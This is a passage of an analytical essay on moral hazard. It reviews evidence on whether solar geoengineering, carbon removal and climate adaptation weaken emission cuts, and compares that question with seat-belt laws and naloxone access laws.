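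Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did more to hide what they were testing. In March 2022 they had 2,284 Americans read three short texts on current topics. Everyone read about abortion and gene editing. The third text was about solar geoengineering for some, ordinary ways of cutting emissions for others, and racism for the rest. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could give the money to a charity.

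| Outcome | Geoengineering text | Emission cuts text | Racism text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 15.4 per cent | 14.3 per cent | 14.8 per cent |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3 per cent | 16.2 per cent | 15.8 per cent |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

The geoengineering group did not differ significantly from the racism group on any of these measures. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that there is no detectable moral hazard, and they state how large an effect they can rule out, which for donations is 5 percentage points. But only about 15 per cent of people gave to the climate charity, so a fall of 5 points would mean losing a third of the donors. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect on donations but not a moderate one.

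People who read about geoengineering had a weaker intention to cut their own emissions than people who read the text about emission cuts, by 0.20 points. Going by the published averages and standard deviations, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 200 experiments. However, the main analysis does not make this comparison, and searching through several outcomes will sometimes turn up a striking result by chance. The difference in donations was also in the opposite direction. Still, the gap suggests that news about geoengineering could do harm by displacing news about cutting emissions, even if it makes no one feel safer. Antoan and colleagues looked for the same effect on support for climate policies and did not find it.

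Merk and Wagner (2023), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, used a much larger sample. They paid to show about 340,000 Facebook users adverts for a large American environmental group, and counted how many people "liked" the group or signed up for its newsletter. In the first campaign, adverts that presented geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy did about as well as adverts for clean technology. The newsletter campaign, aimed at people interested in the environment, had different results.

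| Subject of the advert | Sign-ups, liberals | Sign-ups, moderates | Sign-ups, conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 2.06 per cent | 1.34 per cent | 0.75 per cent |
| Geoengineering, as a distraction from cutting emissions | 0.89 per cent | 0.86 per cent | 0.51 per cent |
| Geoengineering, as a way to avoid cutting emissions | 1.25 per cent | 0.90 per cent | 0.65 per cent |

Among liberals, sign-ups fell by more than half when the advert warned against being distracted by geoengineering, and by about two-fifths when it presented geoengineering as a substitute for emission cuts. Merk and Wagner describe this as crowding out. The effect is large, although the article's title includes the words "little effect".

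But moral hazard is an odd explanation for the drop in sign-ups, because the advert that told people to focus on cutting emissions did worst. Readers may simply have found the unfamiliar technology confusing or unpleasant. The drop also did not appear when Merk and Wagner asked for "likes" instead of sign-ups. The warning then did somewhat better than the plain advert among liberals (3.07 per cent against 2.70) and clearly better among moderates (3.56 against 2.55). Merk and Wagner caution that a Facebook experiment mostly tests how people behave on Facebook.

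### Games in which players affect each other

In all these experiments people decide alone, but countries would respond to one another. Cherry and colleagues tried to capture this with a game for 120 American students. They played in groups of three, and in each round every player had 100 units of play money to spend on reducing losses from a coming disaster, much as countries can cut emissions. In half of the sessions, from the sixth round on, each player could also choose a level of free cooling after seeing how much the group had spent on prevention. The highest level anyone chose applied to everyone. The players wanted different levels, and they lost money if the cooling was above or below the level they wanted.

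Players in both kinds of session spent about 48 units each on prevention in the first five rounds. After that, average spending was 33 units without the cooling option and 41 with it, so the option raised prevention by about a quarter. Groups with the option ended up with about 25 per cent more cooling than was best for them, usually because of the player who wanted the most. Cherry and colleagues suggest that the other players spent more on prevention to reduce the need for cooling.

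This motive is believable, because some countries would lose from a cooler climate. But it also came from the game's rules, under which cooling by one player could harm the others. No player owned fossil fuel assets or could profit by persuading the others that prevention was unnecessary.

*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022) reports an experiment in which one player, the "policymaker", decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others, the "citizens", decided how much to contribute to prevention. Citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected citizens to contribute less and so did not use it, although everyone would have been better off if they had.

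People outside the laboratory may make the same mistake. Merk and colleagues cite surveys and focus groups in which people feared that geoengineering would become an excuse for carbon-intensive lifestyles. In other group discussions, participants said that cutting emissions should remain the priority. If many people expect others to become less supportive of cutting emissions but don't become less supportive themselves, a widespread belief in moral hazard is poor evidence that it exists. That would weaken any argument that relies on how worried experts or officials are, including arguments about nuclear war. Weiler could still be right about leaders, since nobody has observed them making the choice.

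### Models in which governments ease off

Economists can study governments and firms without recruiting them as research subjects, by assuming that they respond sensibly to costs and benefits. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, published in November 2026, a global planner sets a carbon tax equal to the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. When warming reaches 2°C, a country that suffers badly from heat either starts geoengineering or prompts others to start by threatening to do it. Warming then stays at 2°C, however much carbon people emit.

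Moral hazard follows because, if the temperature cannot rise, an extra ton of emissions does no extra damage through heat, and the planner has much less reason to tax it. The planner would still impose some tax because carbon also acidifies the oceans. At 600 parts per million, the tax would be $121 a ton without geoengineering, but only $33 if geoengineering were certain never to stop.

The risk of a termination shock pushes the tax back up, because each ton emitted adds to the hidden warming that would return if the programme ended. Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5 per cent chance each year that it ends for good. The tax is at first lower than it would be without geoengineering, but higher above 665 parts per million. Geoengineering also protects fossil-fuel firms at first, like the "put" in the title, a financial contract that limits its owner's losses. At almost the same concentration,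 however, the firms become worth less than they would be without geoengineering.

The size of the effect depends on several inputs that nobody knows well. The table gives the percentage change from a world without geoengineering.

| Assumption | Carbon tax today | Carbon tax when cooling begins | Value of fossil-fuel firms today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | −3.4 | −45 | +6.5 |
| No breakthrough in clean energy or carbon removal | −14 | −33 | +37 |
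| No permanent economic loss if the programme ends | −4.1 | −51 | +8.3 |
| Larger losses if it ends at moderate carbon levels | −2.1 | −31 | +3.9 |
| Climate damage half as large again | −1.9 | −41 | +5.5 |

The effect on today's tax is small in the main case because cooling starts far in the future, and a breakthrough may make it unnecessary. Without any breakthroughs, the effect is four times as large. Timing matters even more. If a programme were going to hold warming at 1.5°C instead, today's tax would be about 29 per cent lower.

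The tax falls in every row, but the rows are not independent evidence of moral hazard, because they all assume that the planner expects the cooling and taxes only the harm that remains. Given its assumptions, the model shows how far a well-informed government should lower the tax, but it contains no data showing that any government has done so. Hartzmark and Shue suggest that the prospect of geoengineering may help explain why carbon taxes are low and fossil-fuel firms are valuable, but a 3 per cent reduction would explain little. Lobbying and each country's wish to leave the cost of emission cuts to others are more obvious reasons for low carbon taxes.

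The model and the student game produce opposite results mainly because they make different assumptions about who the cooling harms. Hartzmark and Shue count no harm from side effects while a programme is running, so nobody in their model cuts emissions to avoid it. In the game, one player's cooling could hurt the others, who could protect themselves only through prevention. A government that expected to dislike the temperature its neighbours chose would have a reason to cut emissions faster.

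Solar geoengineering might also lead some countries to emit more. In Lehmann's model, countries that want a warmer climate can counteract the cooling, for instance by emitting more greenhouse gases. In one example, one bloc wants the planet 2 degrees cooler and the other wants it 1 degree warmer. Without an agreement, they work against each other and the planet ends up a third of a degree cooler, after nine times the effort needed for that change. Emissions could then rise because a government felt threatened. This would not be moral hazard, but the harm to the climate would be the same.

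### Governments and fossil-fuel firms

One objection to the experiments is that students and survey panels do not set carbon taxes or decide where to drill, and several of the experimenters agree. Merk and colleagues wrote that their results left open whether policymakers or interest groups would do less about emissions. Wagner, who had mostly found no effect using Facebook adverts, said in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. Gunderson (2018), in *The Political Economy of Geoengineering as Plan B*, likewise asks who benefits when geoengineering is presented as a backup plan.

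Critics such as Lin claimed that talk of geoengineering would weaken the public's resolve to cut emissions, and the experiments count against that claim. A critic can still argue that the danger lies with ministers and oil companies, but that is a different claim and needs its own evidence. The experiments should make us more confident that a short, balanced explanation of geoengineering does little harm, but they should barely change our view of oil companies.

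The two claims are connected because companies can try to change public opinion. Researchers mostly test balanced texts, but an oil company would probably write something closer to the optimistic version that Raimi and colleagues tested. It might have a strong motive, since in Hartzmark and Shue's main case geoengineering raises the value of fossil-fuel firms by 59 per cent when cooling begins.

Such a campaign might not persuade many people. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) showed 2,123 American voters messages that presented geoengineering as a complement to emission cuts, a substitute for them or a moral hazard. Whether the source shared the voter's politics mattered far more than the message. But the experiment measured trust in the source and support for geoengineering, so it would not show whether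 a campaign weakened support for emission cuts.

There is a little evidence on experts, who are closer to power than survey panels. Merk and Wagner cite a 2019 survey in which lay people showed moral hazard and experts did not, and another in which experts who expected severe climate damage were less inclined to support geoengineering, except when they expected the damage in their own country. That exception is worrying because ministers answer to voters at home. But experts can support geoengineering without wanting to cut emissions less, and an expert answering a survey doesn't face a minister's pressures.

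Share prices could provide more evidence about firms. If investors expect geoengineering to weaken climate policy, fossil-fuel shares should rise relative to the rest of the market when a government unexpectedly backs research, and fall when one unexpectedly forbids it. Suitable events include the US National Academies' 2021 recommendation of a $100 million to $200 million research programme and Mexico's January 2023 announcement that it would prohibit experiments. Hartzmark and Shue leave such tests to future work. Even if geoengineering adds 6.5 per cent to the value of these firms, any one announcement would probably move their share prices by a small fraction of that, which could be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

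A clear result would show what investors expect governments to do. It is harder to establish whether governments have reduced their efforts to cut emissions. As with nuclear arsenals, nobody can observe what they would have done if the idea of solar geoengineering had never arisen.

### What emission cuts are owed

Even if researchers found that governments cut emissions less because they expected geoengineering, whether that was a harm would depend on how much those governments should have been cutting. Benjamin Hale, a philosopher who considers moral hazard morally neutral, objected in 2012 that the charge of moral hazard often assumes a view of what emission cuts are owed, and to whom, without defending it.

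In the main case of Hartzmark and Shue's model, the planner taxes carbon less when geoengineering is available, yet people are better off by the equivalent of 0.015 per cent of their consumption. Two people could accept every number in the model and still disagree about whether the lower tax is acceptable. Someone who values emission cuts only for the damage they prevent would consider it a sensible adjustment, because geoengineering prevents some of that damage. Someone who thinks polluters have a duty to stop polluting would call it a failure of duty, even if it left everybody richer.

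Anyone who cares only about consequences still has reason to worry. In the model, geoengineering makes people slightly worse off if a programme would last 25 years on average and ending it would do substantial damage even at moderate carbon levels. The model also treats the world as a single household, so gains in a hot country can hide losses elsewhere. Geoengineering also puts most of the risk of a termination shock on future people, who have no say in today's tax.

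The benefit of geoengineering in the model is also larger when governments already do too little to cut emissions, which critics might not expect. If governments tax carbon at only half the right rate, the benefit more than doubles, to 0.038 per cent of consumption, because there is more warming to prevent. Someone who sees emission cuts as a duty could reply that this lets governments use their own neglect as an excuse for geoengineering, but a farmer in a country with deadly heatwaves might not accept that as a good reason to go without it.

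## Carbon removal and climate adaptation: estimates of delayed emission cuts

Governments have already adopted two other climate remedies, carbon removal and adaptation, that critics warned would weaken emission cuts. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, for example by growing forests or filtering the air with machines. Adaptation means coping with a warmer climate, for example by building sea walls or changing crops. Neither case provides a clean test of the warnings. One estimate of the effect of carbon removal is as high as 1.4°C of extra warming, but it assumes that emission cuts would weaken instead of measuring whether they do. Adaptation became accepted before researchers had tested whether talking about it weakened emission cuts.

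### McLaren's three components

Researchers call the feared effect mitigation deterrence, meaning that governments, companies or individuals delay or reduce emission cuts because they expect another remedy. In 2020 Duncan McLaren of Lancaster University estimated how much extra carbon this could leave in the air by 2100 in a world aiming to limit warming to 1.5°C. He added up three components.

| Component | What goes wrong | Extra carbon (billion tonnes) |
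|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | Planned removal replaces emission cuts, then never happens | 50 to 229 |
| Rebounds | Removal causes new emissions, for example when companies use captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil | 25 to 134 |
| Imagined offsets | People put off cuts because they vaguely expect removal to make up for them | 182 to 297 |
| All three | | 371 to 545 |

The total is equivalent to between 1,360 and 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 30 to 45 years of emissions at the current rate.

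The first component comes from climate-economic models. These calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, so they postpone expensive emission cuts if carbon removal will be available later. The scenarios McLaren used remove between 71 and 327 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100. He compared scenarios with more and less removal and judged that about 70 per cent of the removal replaces cuts, though the comparisons gave figures from 35 to 84 per cent. He then assumed that none of the removal happens.

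Total failure is an extreme assumption, but partial failure could also do harm. If governments give up 70 tonnes of cuts for every 100 tonnes of removal they expect, the offset is 70 per cent when all the removal arrives and 100 per cent when only 70 tonnes do. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, report that companies have recently built only 20 per cent of the capacity they planned for newer methods, such as capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air. If only 20 per cent of the expected removal arrived, the offset would be 350 per cent. Governments would presumably notice such a shortfall long before 2100 and go back to cutting emissions, but they could not undo the extra emissions from the delay.

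Imagined offsets come closest to moral hazard, and McLaren had the least evidence for them. He started with 543 billion tonnes of carbon that would cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide to cut, because advocates often suggest that removal will be cheaper than that. He subtracted the emissions that the 1.5°C target still allows and the removal already included in models. He then assumed that people would forgo every remaining cut. If they gave up only a tenth of those cuts, his estimate for imagined offsets would shrink to between 18 and 30 billion tonnes.

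The range for the total is narrower than the components suggest because the components partly cancel out. When the models project more removal, fewer expensive cuts remain to forgo. The lower total of 371 therefore combines the least removal with the most imagined offsets, and the upper total of 545 does the reverse.

### A worst case with a misleading lower end

McLaren converted carbon into degrees by multiplying it by the warming that each trillion tonnes causes. The middle estimate of that warming, 1.65°C, gives 0.6 to 0.9°C of extra warming. The figure of 1.4°C comes from the highest estimate, 2.57°C, and would mean that policies aimed at 1.5°C led to 2.9°C. The lowest estimate he cites, 0.73°C, gives 0.3 to 0.4°C.

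McLaren's result is what he called a plausible worst case, not a forecast. It is not a strict upper bound, because he left out a future with higher emissions, in which imagined offsets alone could exceed 700 billion tonnes. Even the low end of his range, 371 billion tonnes, is a worst case, calculated for a world that expects less removal. The true effect could be zero or even helpful, because McLaren deliberately set aside ways in which removal might speed up emission cuts, such as by making carbon capture cheaper for factories.

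The range is wide because of uncertainty about how much carbon removal models project, and it reflects hardly any uncertainty about how people would respond. Neither McLaren nor Denkenberger had data on that response. Denkenberger's inputs for resilient foods practically ruled out net harm, while McLaren assumed a response so strong that a small effect was impossible.

### What governments have pledged

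Carbon capture has been promised in place of emission cuts before, and the promise failed. Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020) reports that for years governments approved new coal power plants on condition that they were ready for carbon capture equipment. Governments might have approved some of those plants anyway, but the promise of capture clearly made approval easier.

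National plans rely less on removal than McLaren's scenarios do. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that countries have pledged 3.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide removal a year by 2050, compared with 8.8 billion in ambitious 1.5°C scenarios. About 2.2 billion tonnes of removal already happens each year, nearly all of it in forests and soils. The additional 1.4 billion tonnes is about 3 per cent of current emissions, so even if every tonne replaced an emission cut, the loss by mid-century would be modest.

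But most countries do not say how much they will rely on emission cuts and how much on carbon removal. More than 100 have net-zero targets, which commit them to removing as much as they emit. Lebling, Brutschin and colleagues' *Policymaking and governance* (2026) reports that only ten members of the G20 group of large economies gave enough information to estimate their planned removal by forests and land, and only Britain and Australia gave enough for newer methods. A government with a net target can decide later to cut less and remove more, and its plan would not show the change.

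Imagined offsets don't require a pledge, and the promises behind them can be weak. The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's *Demonstration and upscaling* tracks the amount of removal that companies in the industry say they will provide in 2050. The total in the previous edition was 11 billion tonnes a year. One company accounted for 8 billion of that, nearly a fifth of the world's current emissions, and has since taken the figure off its website.

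*Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions* (Ampah, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments set separate requirements for emission cuts and carbon removal, so that one cannot replace the other. Separate requirements would also make any deterrence of emission cuts easier to detect, because anyone could check whether a government had lowered its target for cuts when it raised its target for removal.

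### Microsoft's credits and its emissions

In *Companies' role in scaling up durable carbon dioxide removals*, Mooldijk, Daly and colleagues (2025) examined 35 companies in seven industries. Those that spent heavily on durable removal, which stores carbon for at least 1,000 years, had usually not committed to deep emission cuts. Mooldijk and colleagues suggest that removal may be replacing such cuts. Showing this would require a comparison with similar companies that had bought no removal, but the sample is too small and varied to provide one, with only 35 companies from industries as different as fashion and oil.

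Microsoft has bought 82 per cent of all credits from newer removal methods, so any delay in emission cuts should be clearest there. Its emissions rose from 16 million tonnes in 2024 to 20 million in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Trellis' *The math behind Microsoft's plan to pause carbon removal purchases* reports that the company has contracted for more than 70 million removal credits, enough to keep it carbon neutral for several years after 2030 if it limits the growth of its emissions. A critic could say that Microsoft has paid to keep emitting.

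Microsoft's explanation is that it built data centres and paused some purchases of renewable energy credits. Mooldijk and colleagues report that tech companies' emissions have risen sharply over the past five years, though Google had contracted for only about 2 per cent as much durable removal as Microsoft. Demand for computing is therefore a more likely main cause than removal credits. The mere prospect of buying credits later may still have made all these companies less careful.

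Some of Microsoft's removal may also be counted twice. The company has agreed to buy 3.33 million tonnes from a Stockholm energy company, and Sweden will count the same tonnes towards its national target. Microsoft and Sweden can then each use the same tonne of removal to offset a tonne of their own emissions, which is close to what McLaren meant by imagined offsets. Researchers can find double counting in contracts and national accounts, but they cannot observe whether either party would otherwise have cut its emissions more.

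In April 2026 several news outlets reported that Microsoft was pausing its carbon removal purchases. According to S&P Global, the company replied that it was continuing to build on and support its existing projects. If removal had been holding back Microsoft's emission cuts, a slowdown in buying should eventually lead to faster cuts. But the company could instead give up its goal of removing more carbon than it emits by 2030. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief sustainability officer declined to confirm directly that the company was on track to meet that goal.

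### Emissions in a world that never expected removal

Models hold the temperature target fixed, so assuming less carbon removal requires deeper emission cuts, but governments can change the target. Without any prospect of removal, they might have cut emissions faster, or they might have decided that 1.5°C was out of reach and aimed for 2°C. In the second case, the prospect of removal could have made their policies more ambitious.

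Slow emission cuts can also cause reliance on carbon removal. Lamb and colleagues find that a ten-year delay in ambitious cuts raises the removal needed by 2100 from 841 to 1,005 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Countries that cut slowly will therefore tend to plan for more removal, even if the prospect of removal did not slow their cuts. Kennedy's fallout shelters raised the same problem, because he built them when war already seemed closer.

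Researchers can sometimes estimate emissions that did not happen. *Countries With Ambitious Climate Policies Cut 3 Billion Tons of CO2* (2026) describes a study of 43 economies over two decades, which found that climate policies had prevented about 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2022. The researchers could estimate this by comparing countries with different policies. They could not make the same comparison for the idea of carbon removal, because it reached governments everywhere through the same models and international reports.

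Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single number. In *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) find that conclusions about deterrence in the real world depend on whether researchers study individuals or political and economic structures, and they favour studying structures. Studies of individuals have had mixed results. In 2017 Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that learning about carbon removal could reduce support for emission cuts, whereas most experiments on solar geoengineering have found no such drop.

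*Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, introduces European case studies that take the structural approach. In Denmark, for example, officials and industry gave biochar, a kind of charcoal that farmers can add to soil, a surprisingly large role in climate policy. This let the country plan to keep its intensive livestock farming. Markusson and colleagues argue that deterrence is hard to isolate from the interests and institutions around it.

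A survey would probably miss what happened in Denmark. But if biochar had not existed, a government that wanted to protect its farmers might have found another excuse. The case studies make it more likely that deterrence is real and show how it works, but they provide little evidence of its size. Unless deterrence can be separated from the other causes of delay in climate policy, people will keep judging its size by how much they already blame industry for that delay.

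### How adaptation became acceptable

Adaptation met similar resistance earlier. In 1992 Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called it a "kind of laziness" and an arrogant faith that people could react in time. Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) recall in the *Nature* article *Climate change 2007* that many supporters of emission cuts found the subject distasteful. They quote a comparison with religious conservatives' dislike of sex education, which also rests on the fear that protection encourages dangerous behaviour.

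This reluctance had harmful consequences. Pielke and colleagues give the example of the Philippines, where policymakers had begun to worry about a sea-level rise of 1 to 3 millimetres a year while groundwater pumping was making the land sink by several centimetres a year or more. Officials who attributed flooding only to emissions could miss most of the problem.

Pielke and colleagues give three reasons why the taboo on adaptation could no longer hold. Past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable, and emission cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate. More people were living in places exposed to storms and floods, regardless of emissions. And poor countries were demanding help, notably in a declaration they issued in Delhi in 2002. None of these reasons is evidence that adaptation does not weaken emission cuts.

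Gore's change of mind followed the same pattern. He told *The Economist*, in a passage quoted in Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, that he used to think adaptation took effort away from prevention, but that he changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. In March 2008, in *LA Times on Adaptation*, Pielke was still complaining about the assumption that support for adaptation must reduce support for emission cuts.

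So the taboo seems to have faded mainly because warming made adaptation necessary. The change was reasonable even without evidence on moral hazard, because the benefit of adaptation had grown. Emission cuts cannot prevent the warming that past emissions have already caused, so preparing for that warming, like preparing for volcanic eruptions, cannot weaken efforts to prevent it. Moral hazard is still a concern for warming that people could prevent.

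### Experiments that came afterwards

Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, tested whether learning about adaptation makes people complacent about emissions or reminds them of the danger. In the first experiment, people read a news article about an irrigation technology. Some read that it would reduce vulnerability to drought, others that it would reduce emissions, and the rest read only that it was efficient.

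Political moderates who read about drought gave climate change a higher priority than moderates in the other two groups. They were also more willing to subsidise the technology, but that is a poor measure of support for emission cuts because the technology was itself the adaptation. A second experiment did not reproduce these results. Carrico and colleagues found no evidence in either experiment that discussing adaptation reduced support for emission cuts or concern about climate change.

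In another experiment, by Evans and colleagues, people who first answered questions about adapting to climate change were then more willing to cut their own emissions, for example by flying less. The researchers thought that the questions had made climate change seem more relevant to people's own lives. The study measured only stated intentions.

These experiments count against the fear that any mention of adaptation will make the public complacent. Like the experiments with balanced texts on geoengineering, they provide less evidence about how people would respond to a campaign claiming that emission cuts are unnecessary. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation*, which reports two preregistered experiments in the United States, finds that people's preference for adaptation over emission cuts depends on their political party and on how the researchers describe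 adaptation.

By 2022, climate policies were preventing about 3 billion tonnes of emissions a year. They should have declined after 2007 if accepting adaptation had badly weakened the will to cut emissions. But clean energy also became much cheaper over that period, so policies might have grown even faster if adaptation had remained taboo. This evidence makes a very large effect hard to believe, but it isn't enough to distinguish a small effect from none.

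The effect may also depend on who receives the protection. A sea wall in Bangladesh gives officials in Washington little reason to feel safer, so helping poor countries adapt should create little moral hazard in the countries that emit most. A rich country that protects its own coast has more reason to delay emission cuts, and its neighbours may suffer much of the resulting damage.

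## Seat belts, overdose antidotes and levees: effects that can be counted

Car crashes, drug overdoses and floods happen repeatedly, so researchers can compare places and years with and without a protection against them. Decades of data show that American seat-belt laws save lives on balance. Studies of whether wider access to naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, saves lives have had mixed results, even though overdoses are common. Levees seem to encourage building on flood plains, but the floods that would show the full damage are rare. Denkenberger has compared preparing for catastrophes to wearing a seat belt, but the comparison is only partly apt.

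### Peltzman's claim that safer cars saved nobody

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that these rules had not reduced road deaths.

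Peltzman could not observe how many people would have died without the rules, so he estimated the number from trends in road deaths and their relation to economic and other conditions. The estimate was no higher than the actual number. Since the devices clearly protected people in a crash, he concluded that drivers must be crashing more. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the theory behind this conclusion. Driving fast saves time that drivers can use to earn money. A safer car makes speed less dangerous to them, so they drive faster, and some of the added danger falls on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

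If the deaths caused equalled the deaths prevented, the offset was 100 per cent. The summary of Peltzman's longer study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), makes the weaker claim that the evidence is broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking, which could mean a much smaller offset.

Critics disputed Peltzman's estimate of what would have happened without the rules. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), H. C. Joksch reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Joksch also thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) used the same general approach and found some riskier driving, but the benefit of the devices appeared to far outweigh it.

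Peltzman's method would have been unreliable even with better equations, because he studied one country that introduced the rules nationwide. Anything else that changed American driving in the late 1960s could be mistaken for an effect of the rules. Historians have the same difficulty explaining why nuclear arsenals shrank.

In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would make an undergraduate redo it. He still thought regulation always provokes some offsetting behaviour, and said the remaining debate was about how much.

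### What state belt laws made possible

Putting seat belts in cars does not ensure that people wear them. New York was the first state to require people to buckle up, in December 1984, and by the end of 1997 every state except New Hampshire had done the same. Because the laws took effect in different years, researchers could compare states where drivers had started wearing belts with states where they had not, a comparison Peltzman lacked. A nationwide recession or improvement in cars should affect both groups of states, so it should not explain a difference between them.

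Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, collected state belt-use figures from 1983 to 1997, mostly from observers counting at junctions. They studied deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A belt cannot protect a pedestrian, so belts can affect pedestrian deaths only by changing how people drive.

The table shows how much deaths per mile differ when belt use is 10 per cent higher, according to three ways of analysing the same data.

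| Comparison | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | +1.1 per cent | +1.6 per cent |
| Within each state over time | −0.5 per cent | −1.2 per cent |
| Within each state, using only changes in belt use caused by laws | −1.3 per cent | −0.4 per cent |

The first row links higher belt use with more occupant deaths, probably because people buckle up more where the roads are dangerous. Some earlier studies overlooked this and concluded that belts caused reckless driving. Comparing each state with itself over time removes lasting differences such as weather and terrain. But a state might still promote belts because deaths had risen, so Cohen and Einav relied on changes in belt use that resulted from the laws.

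This works only if states did not pass their laws in response to changes in road deaths. Cohen and Einav found no sign that they did. Legislators mostly argued about individual rights and police discrimination, and a bill's timing depended largely on what else was on the agenda.

In the third row, the fall in deaths inside cars is too large to be due to chance, but the fall outside cars could be. Cohen and Einav estimate that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year.

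*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent. Weaker laws, under which police needed another reason to stop the car, had smaller and less certain effects. Death rates in the states that passed the stronger laws had moved in line with those elsewhere before the laws began, then fell by about 5 per cent in the first year and 9 per cent after four or more years.

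*Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking* uses direct observation of drivers to compare driving in Newfoundland before and after its seat belt law with driving in Nova Scotia, where the law did not apply. The only difference was that Newfoundland drivers became slower relative to Nova Scotia drivers on four-lane expressways.

### How large the offset could still be

These studies rule out the possibility that riskier driving cancelled the whole benefit of belt laws, but not that it cancelled a moderate share. Before the laws, about 31 per cent of front-seat occupants wore belts, and a strong law raised this by 22 percentage points. Laboratory evidence suggests that belts prevent 40 to 50 per cent of front-seat deaths in crashes. If nobody had driven differently, and the new belt wearers had been typical drivers, deaths inside cars should have fallen by 10 to 13 per cent. In one of Anderson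 and colleagues' main analyses, they fell by about 7 per cent.

Riskier driving would explain the whole shortfall if it had made crashes roughly 3 to 7 per cent more common, and it would then have offset between about a third and a half of the law's expected benefit. So small a rise could have this effect because more crashes endanger everyone on the road, while the law protects only people who start wearing a belt because of it.

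The shortfall could also arise because careful people are more likely to obey a belt law. They were already less likely to crash, so their belts save fewer lives. Deaths outside cars help to distinguish the two explanations, because they should rise if belted drivers take more risks but not if those drivers are just more careful people. In the same analysis, these deaths fell by about 7 per cent, though this could be chance. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, a rise of more than about 5 per cent is unlikely. The evidence therefore favours the explanation about careful drivers, but does not quite exclude an offset of a third.

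Some analyses did find more deaths outside cars. In one of Cohen and Einav's, strong laws raised these deaths by about 9 per cent, a rise they could not explain. The effect disappeared when they measured deaths differently, and it was no longer statistically significant in Anderson and colleagues' data to 2019. When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose after states strengthened weak laws. This rise was larger than the fall in deaths inside cars in the data to 1997, but in the data to 2019 the fall was several times the size of the rise.

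This uncertainty does not matter for most purposes, because researchers can count all the deaths. If fewer people die after a law passes, the law has saved lives whether the offset was zero or a third. Researchers cannot count nuclear wars this way, so they have to estimate a food plan's net effect from separate guesses about its benefit and its offset.

Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that police crash reports cannot reveal offsetting behaviour because they leave out everyone who avoided a crash. Researchers can use these reports to measure how well a belt protects people in a crash, but not whether wearing one makes a crash more likely. Controlled tests cannot reveal offsetting behaviour either, because drivers who face no real danger give up no safety by driving faster. Maheshri and Winston think statewide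 totals can give credible answers, but only about policies that happen to differ between states.

### Naloxone and two opposite findings

Naloxone can save a person who has overdosed on opioids if somebody else gives it in time. US regulators approved it in 1971, but legal risks discouraged people from supplying or carrying it. Since 2010 a growing number of states have passed naloxone access laws to reduce those risks. Many have also passed Good Samaritan laws, which protect people from prosecution for drug possession if they call for help at an overdose. According to a Cato Institute research brief, Paul LePage, then governor of Maine, vetoed bills of both kinds, arguing that they would encourage drug use.

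*The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) found evidence for that worry. Like the belt researchers, it compared states that passed laws at different times. Wider access to naloxone led to more opioid-related emergency visits and theft, with no reduction in deaths. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14 per cent.

*With a Little Help from My Friends*, which uses death records from 1999 to 2014, reports the opposite result. Naloxone access laws were associated with a fall of 9 to 11 per cent in opioid-related deaths.

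Both studies use official records of many deaths. But they compare different laws, years and places, and each of these choices could change the answer.

Some naloxone laws only protect people who give the drug from being sued, while others let pharmacists supply it without a doctor's prescription for each customer. Abouk and colleagues (2019) found that overdose deaths fell after pharmacists gained the authority to supply naloxone themselves, but did not clearly fall after weaker laws. A researcher who treats all naloxone laws as the same policy will get an average effect that depends on how many states passed each kind.

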